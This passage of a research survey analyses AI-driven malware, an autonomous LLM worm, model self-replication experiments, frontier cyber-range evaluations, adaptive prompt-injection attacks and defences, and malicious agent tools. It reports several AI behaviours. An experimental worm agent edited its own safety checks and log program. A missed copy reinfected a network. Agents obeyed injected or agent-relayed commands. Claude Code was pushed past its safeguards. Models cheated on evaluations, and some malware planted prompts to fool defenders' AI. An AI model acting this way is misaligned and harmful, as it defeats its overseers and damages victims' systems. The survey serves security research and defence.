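or about 70% of the time. Models that receive the same three facts would probably agree more often than that. The arrangement is therefore closer to one model with three substitutes than to a committee of equals.

The substitutes do make the program more reliable. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) quotes Fetterman explaining that the program can still reach a decision if one or two models refuse or don't respond. If all of them fail, it waits and tries again.

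Repeated queries alone do not give the models feedback, and the accounts in Хакер, Decipher and SC Media describe no step that returns the outcome of an action to the models. The program does send their decisions and explanations, along with stolen data, to the attacker's channel on the chat service Discord. A theft would not change the computer's name or Windows version, and normally would not change the malware's rights. If the models receive only those facts, they cannot tell in a second round whether the first action worked, or even that there was one.

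CLOSEDQUORUM's choices can therefore vary, but only within a fixed set of actions. An analyst can list all of these actions, as with Nimda or WannaCry. A few if-then rules could probably produce much the same choices from the same three facts.

Fetterman's main argument is that CLOSEDQUORUM transfers a whole phase of the attacker's work to the system, which he calls "effort displacement". The program can carry on while its operator sleeps. He writes that AI has so far made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale, but with a person still directing each attack.

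But WannaCry also ran without an operator, so unattended operation is not new. The models choose which action suits each machine, which the malware's author would otherwise have to decide beforehand, but with only three working actions there is little to decide. The argument would be stronger for a program that had more actions to choose from and a record of its earlier results. Fetterman himself describes CLOSEDQUORUM as "an early and limited example", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*.

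It is also uncertain whether the design works. The publicly distributed copy has placeholder API keys and a dummy Discord address. Talos read the decision logic in the code but never observed a complete run. It has not confirmed any attack that used CLOSEDQUORUM, although traces in the file led to 2025 posts about payment-card fraud on criminal forums. According to SC Media, the researchers think the developer planned to offer the program to other criminals and add each customer's keys when building their copy.

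Reading the program's code can show how it would count votes, but not whether four commercial models would return them. Help Net Security therefore overstates the result when it writes that the analysis confirmed that the whole loop "works as designed". The prompt openly addresses each model as a malware strategist, so the models seem more likely to refuse it than HONESTCUE's innocuous request.

### What the provider can cut off

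Malware that relies on a hosted model loses part of its function when its requests fail. The model's provider can disrupt it by closing the account, limiting the number of requests, changing the model or training it to refuse. After finding the PROMPTFLUX malware, Google disabled the associated accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen both Gemini and the classifiers that screen for misuse.

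If the only key in a copy already on a victim's computer stops working, the attacker has to replace the copy or send it a new key. Sending a key requires the kind of channel that CLOSEDQUORUM's design was supposed to make unnecessary. PROMPTFLUX was designed to handle a milder problem, the retirement of a model. It requested the latest stable release of a Gemini model, so it would keep working after Google retired an older one. But Google still controlled when the model changed, and a newer release might refuse requests that an older one had allowed.

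Attackers who lose an API key can steal another, and Google thinks PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group's 2026 report describes a black market in API keys, supplied partly by attacks on poorly secured open-source AI tools, while the rightful owners pay for the use. Closing one account therefore disables the copies of the malware that depend on it but does little to stop the next campaign.

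The same report gives evidence that criminals have few alternatives to commercial models. Sellers advertised a toolkit called Xanthorox as a private, custom-built AI, but it ran on several commercial and third-party products, including Gemini. Google concludes that attackers struggle to build their own models. But its evidence comes disproportionately from misuse of its own services, and it would be much less able to see an attacker who runs an open model privately.

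A provider can also learn a lot about attackers from their prompts. An Iranian state-backed group that Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks asked Gemini for help with a script and pasted in its command server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. The group was still developing its tools, but malware that sends prompts from a victim's computer also exposes its author. How much the provider learns depends on the prompt. PROMPTSTEAL's requests to copy documents are suspicious when seen together, while HONESTCUE's request could have come from any programmer.

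Defenders of ordinary company networks have fewer options. They can't block the providers' addresses without disrupting thousands of legitimate applications that use them every day. Talos recommends looking for combinations of behaviour instead. Few legitimate programs contact several model providers within a short time and also read the Windows process that holds login credentials or inject code into other processes. CLOSEDQUORUM's use of four providers protects it against one refusal or outage but makes its traffic more distinctive. An attacker can avoid relying on providers by using malware that carries its own model.

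### Hunting for the traces

Analysts can also search for the prompts, addresses and keys. Fetterman (2026) calls them "cognitive artifacts" in *Introducing CAIRN*, which presents a free toolkit that looks for them. Talos used CAIRN (Cognitive Artifact Intelligence Research Network) to find CLOSEDQUORUM.

CAIRN works from metadata that other systems have already recorded about a suspect file, such as the text inside it, its behavior in a sandbox and the names antivirus engines gave it. It never downloads or runs the file. Up to 24 filters pick out candidates. One looks for the addresses of model providers, another for software that runs a model on the victim's computer, and a third for the format models use to request tools, if it appears alongside terms for attack techniques.

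YARA rules then sort the candidates into three tiers. The first requires only traces of AI, such as a provider's address, so a harmless chatbot would qualify. The second requires a combination of features that suggests the program uses AI operationally, such as model traces together with a known command-and-control method. The third requires the confirmed fingerprints of a named malware family. CAIRN also graphs the features that samples share, including the account that submitted them, so an analyst can move from one suspicious file to others that may have the same author.

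One filter looks for text that tells analysts' AI systems the file is harmless. Google had found prompts of this kind in FRUITSHELL, a publicly available tool for controlling a compromised computer remotely. Unlike the families above, FRUITSHELL aims its prompts at the defender's model and doesn't need one of its own. Help Net Security reports that Talos traced one such trick to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks, and that the trick appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers.

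A malware author can hide the prompt and the provider's address from a text search by encrypting them inside the file. The sandbox record may still show the program contacting the provider, but only if the program runs normally in the sandbox. The first tier is also becoming less informative as more developers add AI to their products, because ordinary software increasingly contains the same addresses and tool formats.

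CAIRN's early results suggest that this malware is rare. Fetterman told reporters that he had expected a boom after LAMEHUG, but when he reviewed the field about a year later, he found roughly nine named families, some of them research demonstrations. CAIRN has since found about 20 more samples, according to TechSpot. The true number is probably higher, since a search for traces misses programs that hide them well, but the count also includes files that may never have reached a victim.

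This kind of malware has received more publicity than the number of cases justifies. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* criticises security companies for rushing to present narrow proofs of concept as the first AI attack of their kind, and argues that most activity still depends heavily on people and conventional tools. Recorded Future also sells security services, but Google reached a similar judgement in February 2026. It had seen no AI technique in malware that fundamentally changed the threat, although it expected the experiments to increase.

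## Attack agents that change plan after a failure

The malware in the previous section used a model only for small jobs, such as writing a command or choosing from a short menu. In a few experiments, and in at least one reported campaign, a model has run most or all of an intrusion. The agent examines a computer it has never seen, picks a likely weakness, attacks, reads the result and decides what to try next. Because each step depends on how the target responded to the last one, two machines on the same network may face quite different attacks.

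### Encoded and generated logic

Guan and colleagues built their AI-driven worm to test whether it could spread through a network of dissimilar machines using generated logic, which a model composes during an attack. Encoded logic, which is written before an attack, can do more than WannaCry did, so it is a stronger baseline than WannaCry alone. Penetration testers, who attack networks with the owners' permission, use toolkits of ready-made attacks that a script can try one after another. But the script can't interpret an ambiguous reply or combine two findings into an attack that isn't in the toolkit.

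Changing plan after a failure matters most for weaknesses that differ from machine to machine. Such a weakness might be a default password, a system file that any user can edit, or a web form that passes text straight to a database. The attacker has to explore each machine to find the weakness and learn what it allows, and no single patch removes the whole class. A catalogued flaw, by contrast, belongs to particular versions of a product. One attack, often already public, works on most unpatched copies after some adjustment, and a patch stops it. Traditional worms have mostly relied on catalogued flaws. The test network contained both kinds of weakness.

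### A worm in a sealed network

The network had 33 virtual machines: 25 running Linux, four running Windows and four imitating devices such as a printer and a camera. Each had at least one planted weakness. The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, from a single machine it already controlled. It had no prior knowledge of the network and no human help. The worm used one open-weight model from 2025, which anybody can download and run. The model fits on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory, and the researchers did not retrain it. The worm sends nothing to a commercial provider, so no provider can close its account.

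The worm repeats a cycle in which separate calls to the model plan an attack on the current target, compare the plan with what has already failed, choose an action, summarise the result, and judge whether the attack is making progress. After several negative judgements in a row, the worm drops its hypothesis about the target's weakness and tries another. If it runs out of steps, it moves to a different machine. Once it controls a machine, it installs a copy of itself, which then looks for new targets.

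In an average run, the worm correctly identified the weaknesses of 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and installed working copies on 20.4. The longest line of copies reached seven generations. The paper states that the worm exploited "73.8% of the network", but that figure is a percentage of the 31.3 machines whose weaknesses it had identified. The worm exploited 70.0% of all 33 machines. The paper's figure for copies, 61.8%, is a percentage of all 33.

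Single attempts were much less reliable. The worm found the right weakness in 82% of attempts, and 44% of exploitation attempts succeeded. In 66% of the exploitation failures, the worm's small model chose a suitable technique but wrote a malformed payload (the code or input that carries out the attack), for example with an unmatched quotation mark or a wrong tool setting. In another 25%, it identified the kind of weakness to look for but could not find the part of the machine that had it. A second language model assigned these causes from the logs, so their percentages are less certain than the counts of machines, which the researchers checked by inspecting each machine directly.

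The worm exploited 52% of the catalogued flaws it identified and 55% of the general weaknesses, for which it had no public attack to adapt. This comparison is the best evidence that the worm generated its own attack logic, and it shows that the worm was not simply replaying known attacks. The two rates are averages over different machines, so they do not show that the two kinds of weakness are equally hard to exploit in general.

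Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. On two of the three, it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and needed only a single retrieved document with public attack instructions. The worm could therefore use new public instructions without anyone rewriting its program, but it did not discover these flaws itself.

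### What repeated attempts can achieve

Guan and colleagues argue that a growing population of copies makes up for the fragility of each attempt, because another copy can return to a machine that the first failed to take. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.44, this gives an 82% chance (1 − 0.56³) of at least one success after three attempts and 94% after five. On these figures, an attacker who kept trying would soon be almost certain to succeed.

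Yet after seven days the worm still did not control about ten machines per run, and too few attempts do not explain this. On the hardest machine, the worm made 54 attempts over the 15 runs, or 3.6 per run, and succeeded once. The formula with the average p = 0.44 predicts control of that machine in almost nine runs out of ten. The worm took control of another machine at the first attempt in every run, so the average does not fit that machine either.

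Averaging over unequal targets makes persistence look more effective than it is. Suppose 88% of attempts succeed on one machine and none succeed on another. After three attempts on each, the attacker will almost certainly control the first machine and will never control the second, so the expected share is about 50%. Applying the mean success rate of 44% to both machines would instead predict 82%. On the hardest machine in the experiment, with a success rate of 1 in 54, the attacker would need more than 90 attempts to have an 82% chance of success.

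The attempts were not independent either. All copies ran the same model, so a gap in its knowledge could make them all fail. A botched attack sometimes left the target's software unresponsive, which made the next attempt harder. But the copies also shared the passwords they found, which could make later attempts easier, because some machines were vulnerable only to an attacker who had already taken a password from somewhere else.

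The paper's results by machine add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34% rather than 44%. The difference may come from averaging the 33 machines' own success rates, which gives about 45%. The researchers say they use such averages for some rates so that hard machines, which accumulate failures, do not dominate. With p = 0.34, the formula gives 71% after three attempts and 87% after five.

### The harness's share of the adaptation

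Ordinary software made many of the decisions that look like adaptation. The model judged whether an attack was making progress, but a counter in the harness forced the change of plan. Without the counter, according to Guan and colleagues, the model persisted with fundamentally flawed approaches. The harness also checked that the worm had gained access before letting it start the next phase, and kept discovered passwords in the context. It responded to common error messages by adding advice to the next prompt, such as guidance on attacking databases after a database error.

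Copying the worm to a new machine depended even more on prepared tools. The model often made errors when setting up the software by itself, so the researchers gave it tools for packaging the code, installing its dependencies and starting the copy. With these tools, it got a copy running on 88% of the machines it controlled. The model then only had to handle cases where the tools failed.

The clearest sign that the model contributed something the harness did not came when a mistake in the researchers' setup made software downloads fail on one machine. The agent worked out the cause from the error message and downloaded the software by another route, although its instructions didn't cover this kind of problem.

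Nobody has measured how much the model and each part of the harness contribute to the agent's success. The researchers report that a plain version, with a single prompt and free use of the tools, "fails rapidly", but they give no success rate for it, and they did not test the harness with its parts removed one at a time. Their conclusion that harness design is the binding constraint is also hard to reconcile with the malformed payloads, which they attribute to the limits of a small model.

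### Containment outside the agent's reach

The agent several times changed its own code after a failure, including safety checks that the researchers had put there. The researchers concluded that a safeguard the agent can edit does not count as a boundary. In their experiment, the real barriers were in the software that runs the virtual machines. An administrator inside a virtual machine cannot alter that software, and the barriers held. A copy of the agent could also rewrite the program that kept its log, so the researchers confirmed each infection from outside.

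They also made a mistake that shows how much an agent's stored memory matters. In one run, which they left out of the results, they accidentally packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found them, passed them to its other copies and spread much faster. The researchers then stopped every copy except one they overlooked, which still had the passwords and infected the network again. A defender who removes the copies without changing the passwords could see the network reinfected in the same way.

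### A weakness on every machine and nobody watching

The test network had no antivirus software, active firewall or other defence, and every machine could reach every other. Real networks mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones, and somebody usually monitors them. The experiment therefore shows how the worm behaves when it can always find a vulnerability and no one tries to stop it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the worm experiment as stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. It correctly points out that patching, dividing a network into segments, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords would still block the worm's routes. Guan and colleagues recommend several of the same measures, though they would question how long such measures will suffice. They deliberately gave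 the worm no means of hiding, so it produced recognisable traffic. They argue that a future attacker could have the model devise ways to avoid detection. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

Monitoring would change the arithmetic of repeated attempts. Suppose defenders catch each attempt with probability d before it takes effect, and then shut the attacker out for good. With unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever taking the machine is

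(1 − d)p / [1 − (1 − d)(1 − p)].

If d = 0.1, an attacker still takes a machine with p = 0.44 about 80% of the time, but takes the hardest machine in the experiment, with p = 1/54, only 14% of the time. The value of d is invented, and real attempts are not independent. Still, even modest monitoring gives the most protection to machines that an attacker can take only through repeated attempts.

The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Worms that replay a fixed attack spread as fast as the network allows. The researchers expect faster hardware and better models to shorten the delay, but for now defenders have more time to respond than they had with WannaCry.

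The claim that the worm sustains itself on stolen computing power rests on separate tests of its parts. In the 15 main runs, a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network ran the model. In another test, the researchers gave the worm administrator access to machines with GPUs, and it set up its own model there in 22 of 32 attempts. They estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them large enough to run the model. But that total includes the big cloud data centres, so it gives little indication of how often an ordinary company's network contains such a GPU.

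Outside researchers cannot yet check most of this because the preprint understandably omits much of the harness and does not name the model. It was still under peer review when it appeared.

### Copying a model from machine to machine

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Palisade, studied the step that the main runs of the worm experiment left out. The agent received a single prompt to break into a named server, take its login details and install a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Each server had one easily exploited weakness, suitable GPUs and no defences.

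Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can copy the weights of Claude or GPT models, so agents running on these models installed a Qwen model instead. Strictly speaking, they did not replicate themselves, and their results measure skill at hacking and installation.

| Model | Runs | Runs without refusal | Working copies | Share of runs without refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
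| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The study's headline rates exclude refusals. That makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could do with an open model, since the attacker can retrain it not to refuse. The last column is closer to what the models did as supplied, but refusals varied erratically between targets. The largest Qwen model refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second, and 78% against the third and its alternative.

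The models differed mostly in what they managed after breaking in. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained administrator control in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 copies (81%). Installing a model server is a long task in which any of several steps can fail, so a model that can read an error and recover is more likely to finish. Both models used the same harness, so the model itself matters a great deal, even if a good harness can make up for some of a small model's weaknesses.

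The harness probably mattered too. The worm's rate was 22 out of 32 (69%) with purpose-built tools. The Qwen agents used general coding tools, and among runs in which they already had administrator control, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 9 of 30 (30%) and Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 28 (57%). The comparison is rough because the models and machines also differed.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could attack the next server. Starting from saved copies of successful installations, the largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second server and 6% at the third. If these rates and the rate at the first server applied in sequence, with no second attempts, about one chain in 900 would get through all three. A worm could try again after a failure, however, as the one in the sealed network did. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B passed through three servers, in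 the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This shows that a full chain is possible, but a single case can't establish how often one would succeed.

The researchers pointed the agent at each server and did not test whether it could find vulnerable machines with GPUs on the internet. They think this would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

### A campaign with people at the decision points

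The best-known real case is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a group it calls GTG-1002. According to Guan and colleagues' summary of the company's report, the attackers got around the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to explore networks, develop attacks, collect passwords and take data. Claude carried out 80–90% of the operations by itself, and people intervened at four to six critical points in each campaign.

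The 90% figure warrants caution, partly because it comes from the company whose product the attackers used. It also counts a routine scan the same as the decision that determines whether an intrusion succeeds, so people could have directed the campaign quite closely by making that decision themselves, even if the AI carried out 90% of the operations. Guan and colleagues compare the report with controlled tests, which they say give "a more measured picture". In those tests, leading models solved about half of the easy hacking challenges and failed at harder ones, and none of 17 models in one assessment completed a whole attack against state-of-the-art defences.

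Those tests date from 2024 and 2025 and mostly concern single machines, so they don't refute Anthropic's account. But they make it unlikely that Claude could have done the same work at that time without people deciding when to step in.

### Thirty-two steps to a takeover

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built the most useful test for comparing newer models, "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on the same company network each time. The agent starts with access to the network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

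A long chain shows why recovery from failure matters so much. If every step succeeds with probability p and the agent gets k independent attempts at each, the chance of completing n steps is

[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]ⁿ.

With p = 0.44, n = 32 and one attempt per step, the chance of completing every step is about four in a trillion. With seven attempts per step, it is 57%. An agent that can try again can therefore succeed despite frequent failures, as long as it doesn't get stuck, while a program that cannot respond to a failure needs near-perfect reliability at every step.

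Weaker models got stuck. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Further attempts did not get it past the obstacle, and in the worm experiment, further attempts rarely succeeded against the hardest machine. AISI could not tell from such stalls whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

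In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview initially completed it in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

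The latest results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation that UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) updated in August. Four publicly released closed models had completed the range by then, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in 1 of 10 runs. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the evaluators tested with their safeguards switched off.

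Ten runs are too few for a precise rate. For 3 successes in 10, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10 it runs from 31% to 83%. Within months, the results went from no completions to several models completing the range, and the evidence for that change is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking among those models. AISI has reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some completed runs may not have followed the intended path.

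The range shares the main weakness of the worm experiment. It has no active defenders, does not penalize actions that would raise an alarm, and contains an attack path that its designers put there. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access, but they do not claim that it can attack well-defended ones.

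Open models matter most for a self-sustaining worm because only they can run on stolen hardware. AISI found that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A full-length run on the range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker could afford many runs. However, AISI ran these models through outside providers, and its results do not show how far a model that fits on one stolen GPU would get.

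## Prompt injections that adapt to the target's responses

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text for somebody else's agent to read, whereas the attackers in the previous section ran their own agents. If the attacker can watch how the agent responds, they can revise the text and try again. A defence that stops every injection on a fixed list may therefore still fail against one that a program has rewritten a hundred times.

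### From a document to a calendar

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's delivery schedule, and somebody has added an instruction to the schedule for any AI assistant to put a coffee break in the reader's calendar. In the earlier notation, the agent opens the schedule (a1) and receives its text, including the added instruction (o1). An agent that resists the injection writes the summary next. One that follows it first adds the coffee break (a2), receives a confirmation (o2) and then writes the summary (a3). The user gets a correct summary and may not notice the calendar entry for days.

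The added line can spread further if the agent passes its notes to a second agent that handles bookings. The second agent never sees the schedule, only a request from the first agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models from July 2025 with harmful commands. Seventeen models obeyed when the command came from the user, 15 when it was in a document they retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. The paper concludes that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. This is plausible, but only three or four models had resisted either of the other routes, so the evidence for extra trust comes from those few.

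The first agent might also save the instruction. If the harness stores a note that this user likes coffee breaks, the agent may add another break next week, when the schedule is no longer open. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) call this memory contamination in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*. The attacker plants the text in one session and the damage happens in a later one, so an investigator who reads only the later session finds a harmless request and the agent's own notes.

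A useful defence has to make the agent ignore the added line and still use the rest of the schedule. An agent that stopped whenever a document contained an instruction could protect itself, but the user would get no summary. Researchers therefore measure both how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "adaptive attack" has two meanings. In machine learning it usually means an attack by someone who knows the defence, which the paper calls defence-adaptive. In computer security it means an attack refined by repeatedly interacting with the target. The paper calls this iterative-adaptive, and the attacker changes the injected text across attempts according to how the agent responds. A static attack places pre-written text in the material once and never changes it.

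An attack can be defence-adaptive without being iterative. An attacker who knows that a filter removes certain phrases can write one injection that avoids them and never revise it. An attacker might also revise an injection 200 times without knowing what the defence is.

### How an attacker uses the feedback

Attackers can use the agent's responses to search for an injection that works. One model writes a candidate injection, the agent runs with it in place, and a second model scores how close the agent came to doing what the attacker wanted. For example, if the injection tells the agent to add a calendar event, an attempt in which the agent opens the calendar but adds nothing scores higher than one in which it ignores the injection. The first model then uses the scores to write new candidates. TAP, a widely used search method, branches out from the best candidates and drops the rest. Genetic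 search keeps a varied collection of candidates and alters them to produce new ones.

Search leaves the attacking model's weights unchanged, so it is a form of iterative refinement. Reinforcement learning changes them. The attacking model writes a group of candidates, and each earns a reward r of 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training method that He and colleagues use then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

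A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Candidates with a positive A become more likely in future and those with a negative A less likely. If one candidate in a group of six succeeds, μ is 1/6 and σ is about 0.37, so the success gets about +2.2 and each failure about −0.45.

If all six attacks in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker model learns nothing from them. A search can still identify which failure came closest, so it is more useful against a strong defence. But a search starts again for each new task, while a trained attacker can apply what it learned to unseen tasks. He et al. therefore use reinforcement learning to produce thousands of attacks for training a defence, and search to test that defence.

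### Many attacks and few strategies

Developers often harden an agent by attacking it, collecting the injections that work and training it to resist them. He et al. found that the attack method with the most successes does not always supply the best training material. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, two existing methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer, succeeded on 69% and 33% of the training tasks. They trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tried three new attacks on both copies. The most successful of these worked against the PISmith-trained copy on 19 of 40 tasks and against the RL-Hammer-trained copy on 11.

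The likely explanation is that the attacking model finds one trick that works and keeps rewording it. PISmith and RL-Hammer both reward variety, but they measure it by wording, which a model can change while reusing the same trick. The evidence is uneven, though, because PISmith's attacks gave the worse defence in only three of four comparisons, and in one of those three the difference was a single task.

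PIPETTE, the method that He and colleagues propose, rewards new strategies instead. A model describes how each successful injection drew the agent away from the user's task, and software reduces thousands of such descriptions to 32 recurring components. For each new attack, another model grades how fully the known components explain it, on a scale E from 0 to 1. The attack then earns an extra reward of

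s(1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if not. A successful rewording of an old trick, with E = 0.95, earns 0.05, while a successful attack of a mostly new kind, with E = 0.2, earns 0.8. Nobody has compared the grader's judgements with those of people, so it is uncertain how well E measures novelty.

In the second stage, the agent learns to make two checks before each action. It looks for instructions in the material it has just read, and it checks that every planned tool call serves the user's goal. The developers know where the injection is during training, so they compare how likely each word of the agent's output would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the agent had been told to obey it. This comparison shows the agent which parts of a long run went wrong, which a single pass-or-fail result would not.

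### A fixed test and a search

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against three open models. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also train the agent. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. The last column shows the share of 97 ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Defence | Static attacks (average of five) | TAP | Genetic search | Ordinary tasks completed |
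|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 40% | 70% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 15% | 30% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in only | 47.3% | 50% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
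| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.2% | 5% | 10% | 49.5% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, static attacks beat SecOPD in 11 of 2,100 runs (0.52%), while genetic search beat it on 30% of tasks.

These two numbers are not directly comparable. The static attacks covered 420 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, while the search covered only 40 of them. He and colleagues chose those 40 because static attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B. The search also had up to 248 attempts at each combination. Its success rate on the full set would be at least 12 of 420, or 2.9%, but the exact rate is unknown.

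SecOPD and PIPETTE can be compared directly because both faced the same search on the same 40 combinations. Their results on the static test were nearly identical, at 0.52% and 0.48%, but the search beat SecOPD 12 times and PIPETTE twice. A developer who ran only the static test would have had no reason to prefer either. PIPETTE had one advantage because its training tasks came from a benchmark that shares tools and some attack goals with the test, although no task appears in both.

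The hardening barely reduced ordinary performance. Each of PIPETTE's three agents completed within one task of its undefended version's total, while SecOPD completed nine fewer and Meta-SecAlign ten fewer. Performance under attack is harder to judge, because an agent can finish the user's task and also carry out the attacker's. Under genetic search, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task in 90% of cases with PIPETTE and 92.5% with SecOPD. Some filters block attacks but leave the agent unable to do its work. PromptGuard, which discards suspicious documents, let through only 0.24% of one kind of attack on Qwen3-4B, but the agent completed just 16% of the users' tasks because it had lost the information it needed.

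### The cost and limits of the search

Each attempt in a search requires a complete run of the agent, plus calls to the attacking and judging models. Running both searches on all 420 combinations would have taken up to 209,160 runs for every row of the table, so He and colleagues used 40 combinations. Each attempt also has to change the text, because the tested agents gave the same output for the same input. The formula for independent retries used for the worm therefore does not apply here.

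The attacking model had only four billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best static attack succeeded on 30% of the 420 combinations, while genetic search succeeded on 17.5% of 40 supposedly easier ones. A search by a weak model can therefore do worse than one well-chosen text, and PIPETTE's low rates may partly reflect a weak attacker. He et al. acknowledge that a larger budget might succeed more often.

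In another respect, the test favoured the attacker, because the search had access to every tool call and every result the agent received. A stranger who emails somebody's assistant usually sees only the reply, if there is one, and 250 emails to the same person would attract attention. The attacker could instead practise on a private copy of the same agent and send only the injection that worked, which would be a static attack from the victim's side. The study did not test how well such an injection works against an agent with different tools or instructions.

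PIPETTE's evaluation also did not include defence-adaptive attacks. Both searches used their standard prompts, with no information about PIPETTE. An attacker who knew which two checks the agent makes might do better.

### Tools that an agent installs

Agents get many of their tools from public platforms, one of which lists more than 934,000. An attacker can upload a tool that does something useful and also steals files, then wait for a user to install it and an agent to choose it. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models can write such tools in bulk. It defined 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including sending out stored passwords, deleting the agent's memory and tying up the processor.

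The pipeline runs every candidate in a controlled environment with mock files, passwords and servers, where a program called the verifier checks that the intended harm took place. The verifier also rejects any candidate whose structure is too similar to that of an earlier tool. The next prompt then includes the earlier tool's name and an instruction to avoid its structure.

Without the verifier, three open models with their safety training removed produced working tools in an average of 79%, 66% and 56% of attempts. With it, the rate was 100% for every model and behaviour. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the pipeline keeps trying until a candidate passes and the rate counts only accepted tools, although each accepted tool also worked in ten fresh tests. The number of attempts is a better measure of what feedback contributes. Including the similarity feedback in the prompt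 reduced it from 77 to 6.5 in the hardest case for Microsoft's Phi-4, but barely changed it in easy cases. Commercial models with their safety training intact also produced all 13 kinds of tool, at an average of one to three cents per tool.

VirusTotal's antivirus engines missed all 1,300 tools. The study's six detectors combined caught many, but they missed 85% of the tools that tie up a graphics processor and flagged about two thirds of 1,147 harmless software projects. None of the detectors was part of the loop, so the model received no feedback from them.

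MalTool's feedback comes from the attacker's own test environment, as in the experiments on code rewritten before release. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's agent. Hu and colleagues did not test how often users would install these tools or how often agents would select them. Other researchers have studied how attackers word a tool's description to encourage both.

### A corrupted agent among others

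An attacker who controls one agent in a team can use the other agents' replies as feedback. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) built five simulated teams, including a travel agency, a financial newspaper and a small software company. They listed 238 harmful actions, such as making an unauthorised purchase or deleting files. For each action, they corrupted every agent in turn, telling it to keep playing its role while manipulating the others.

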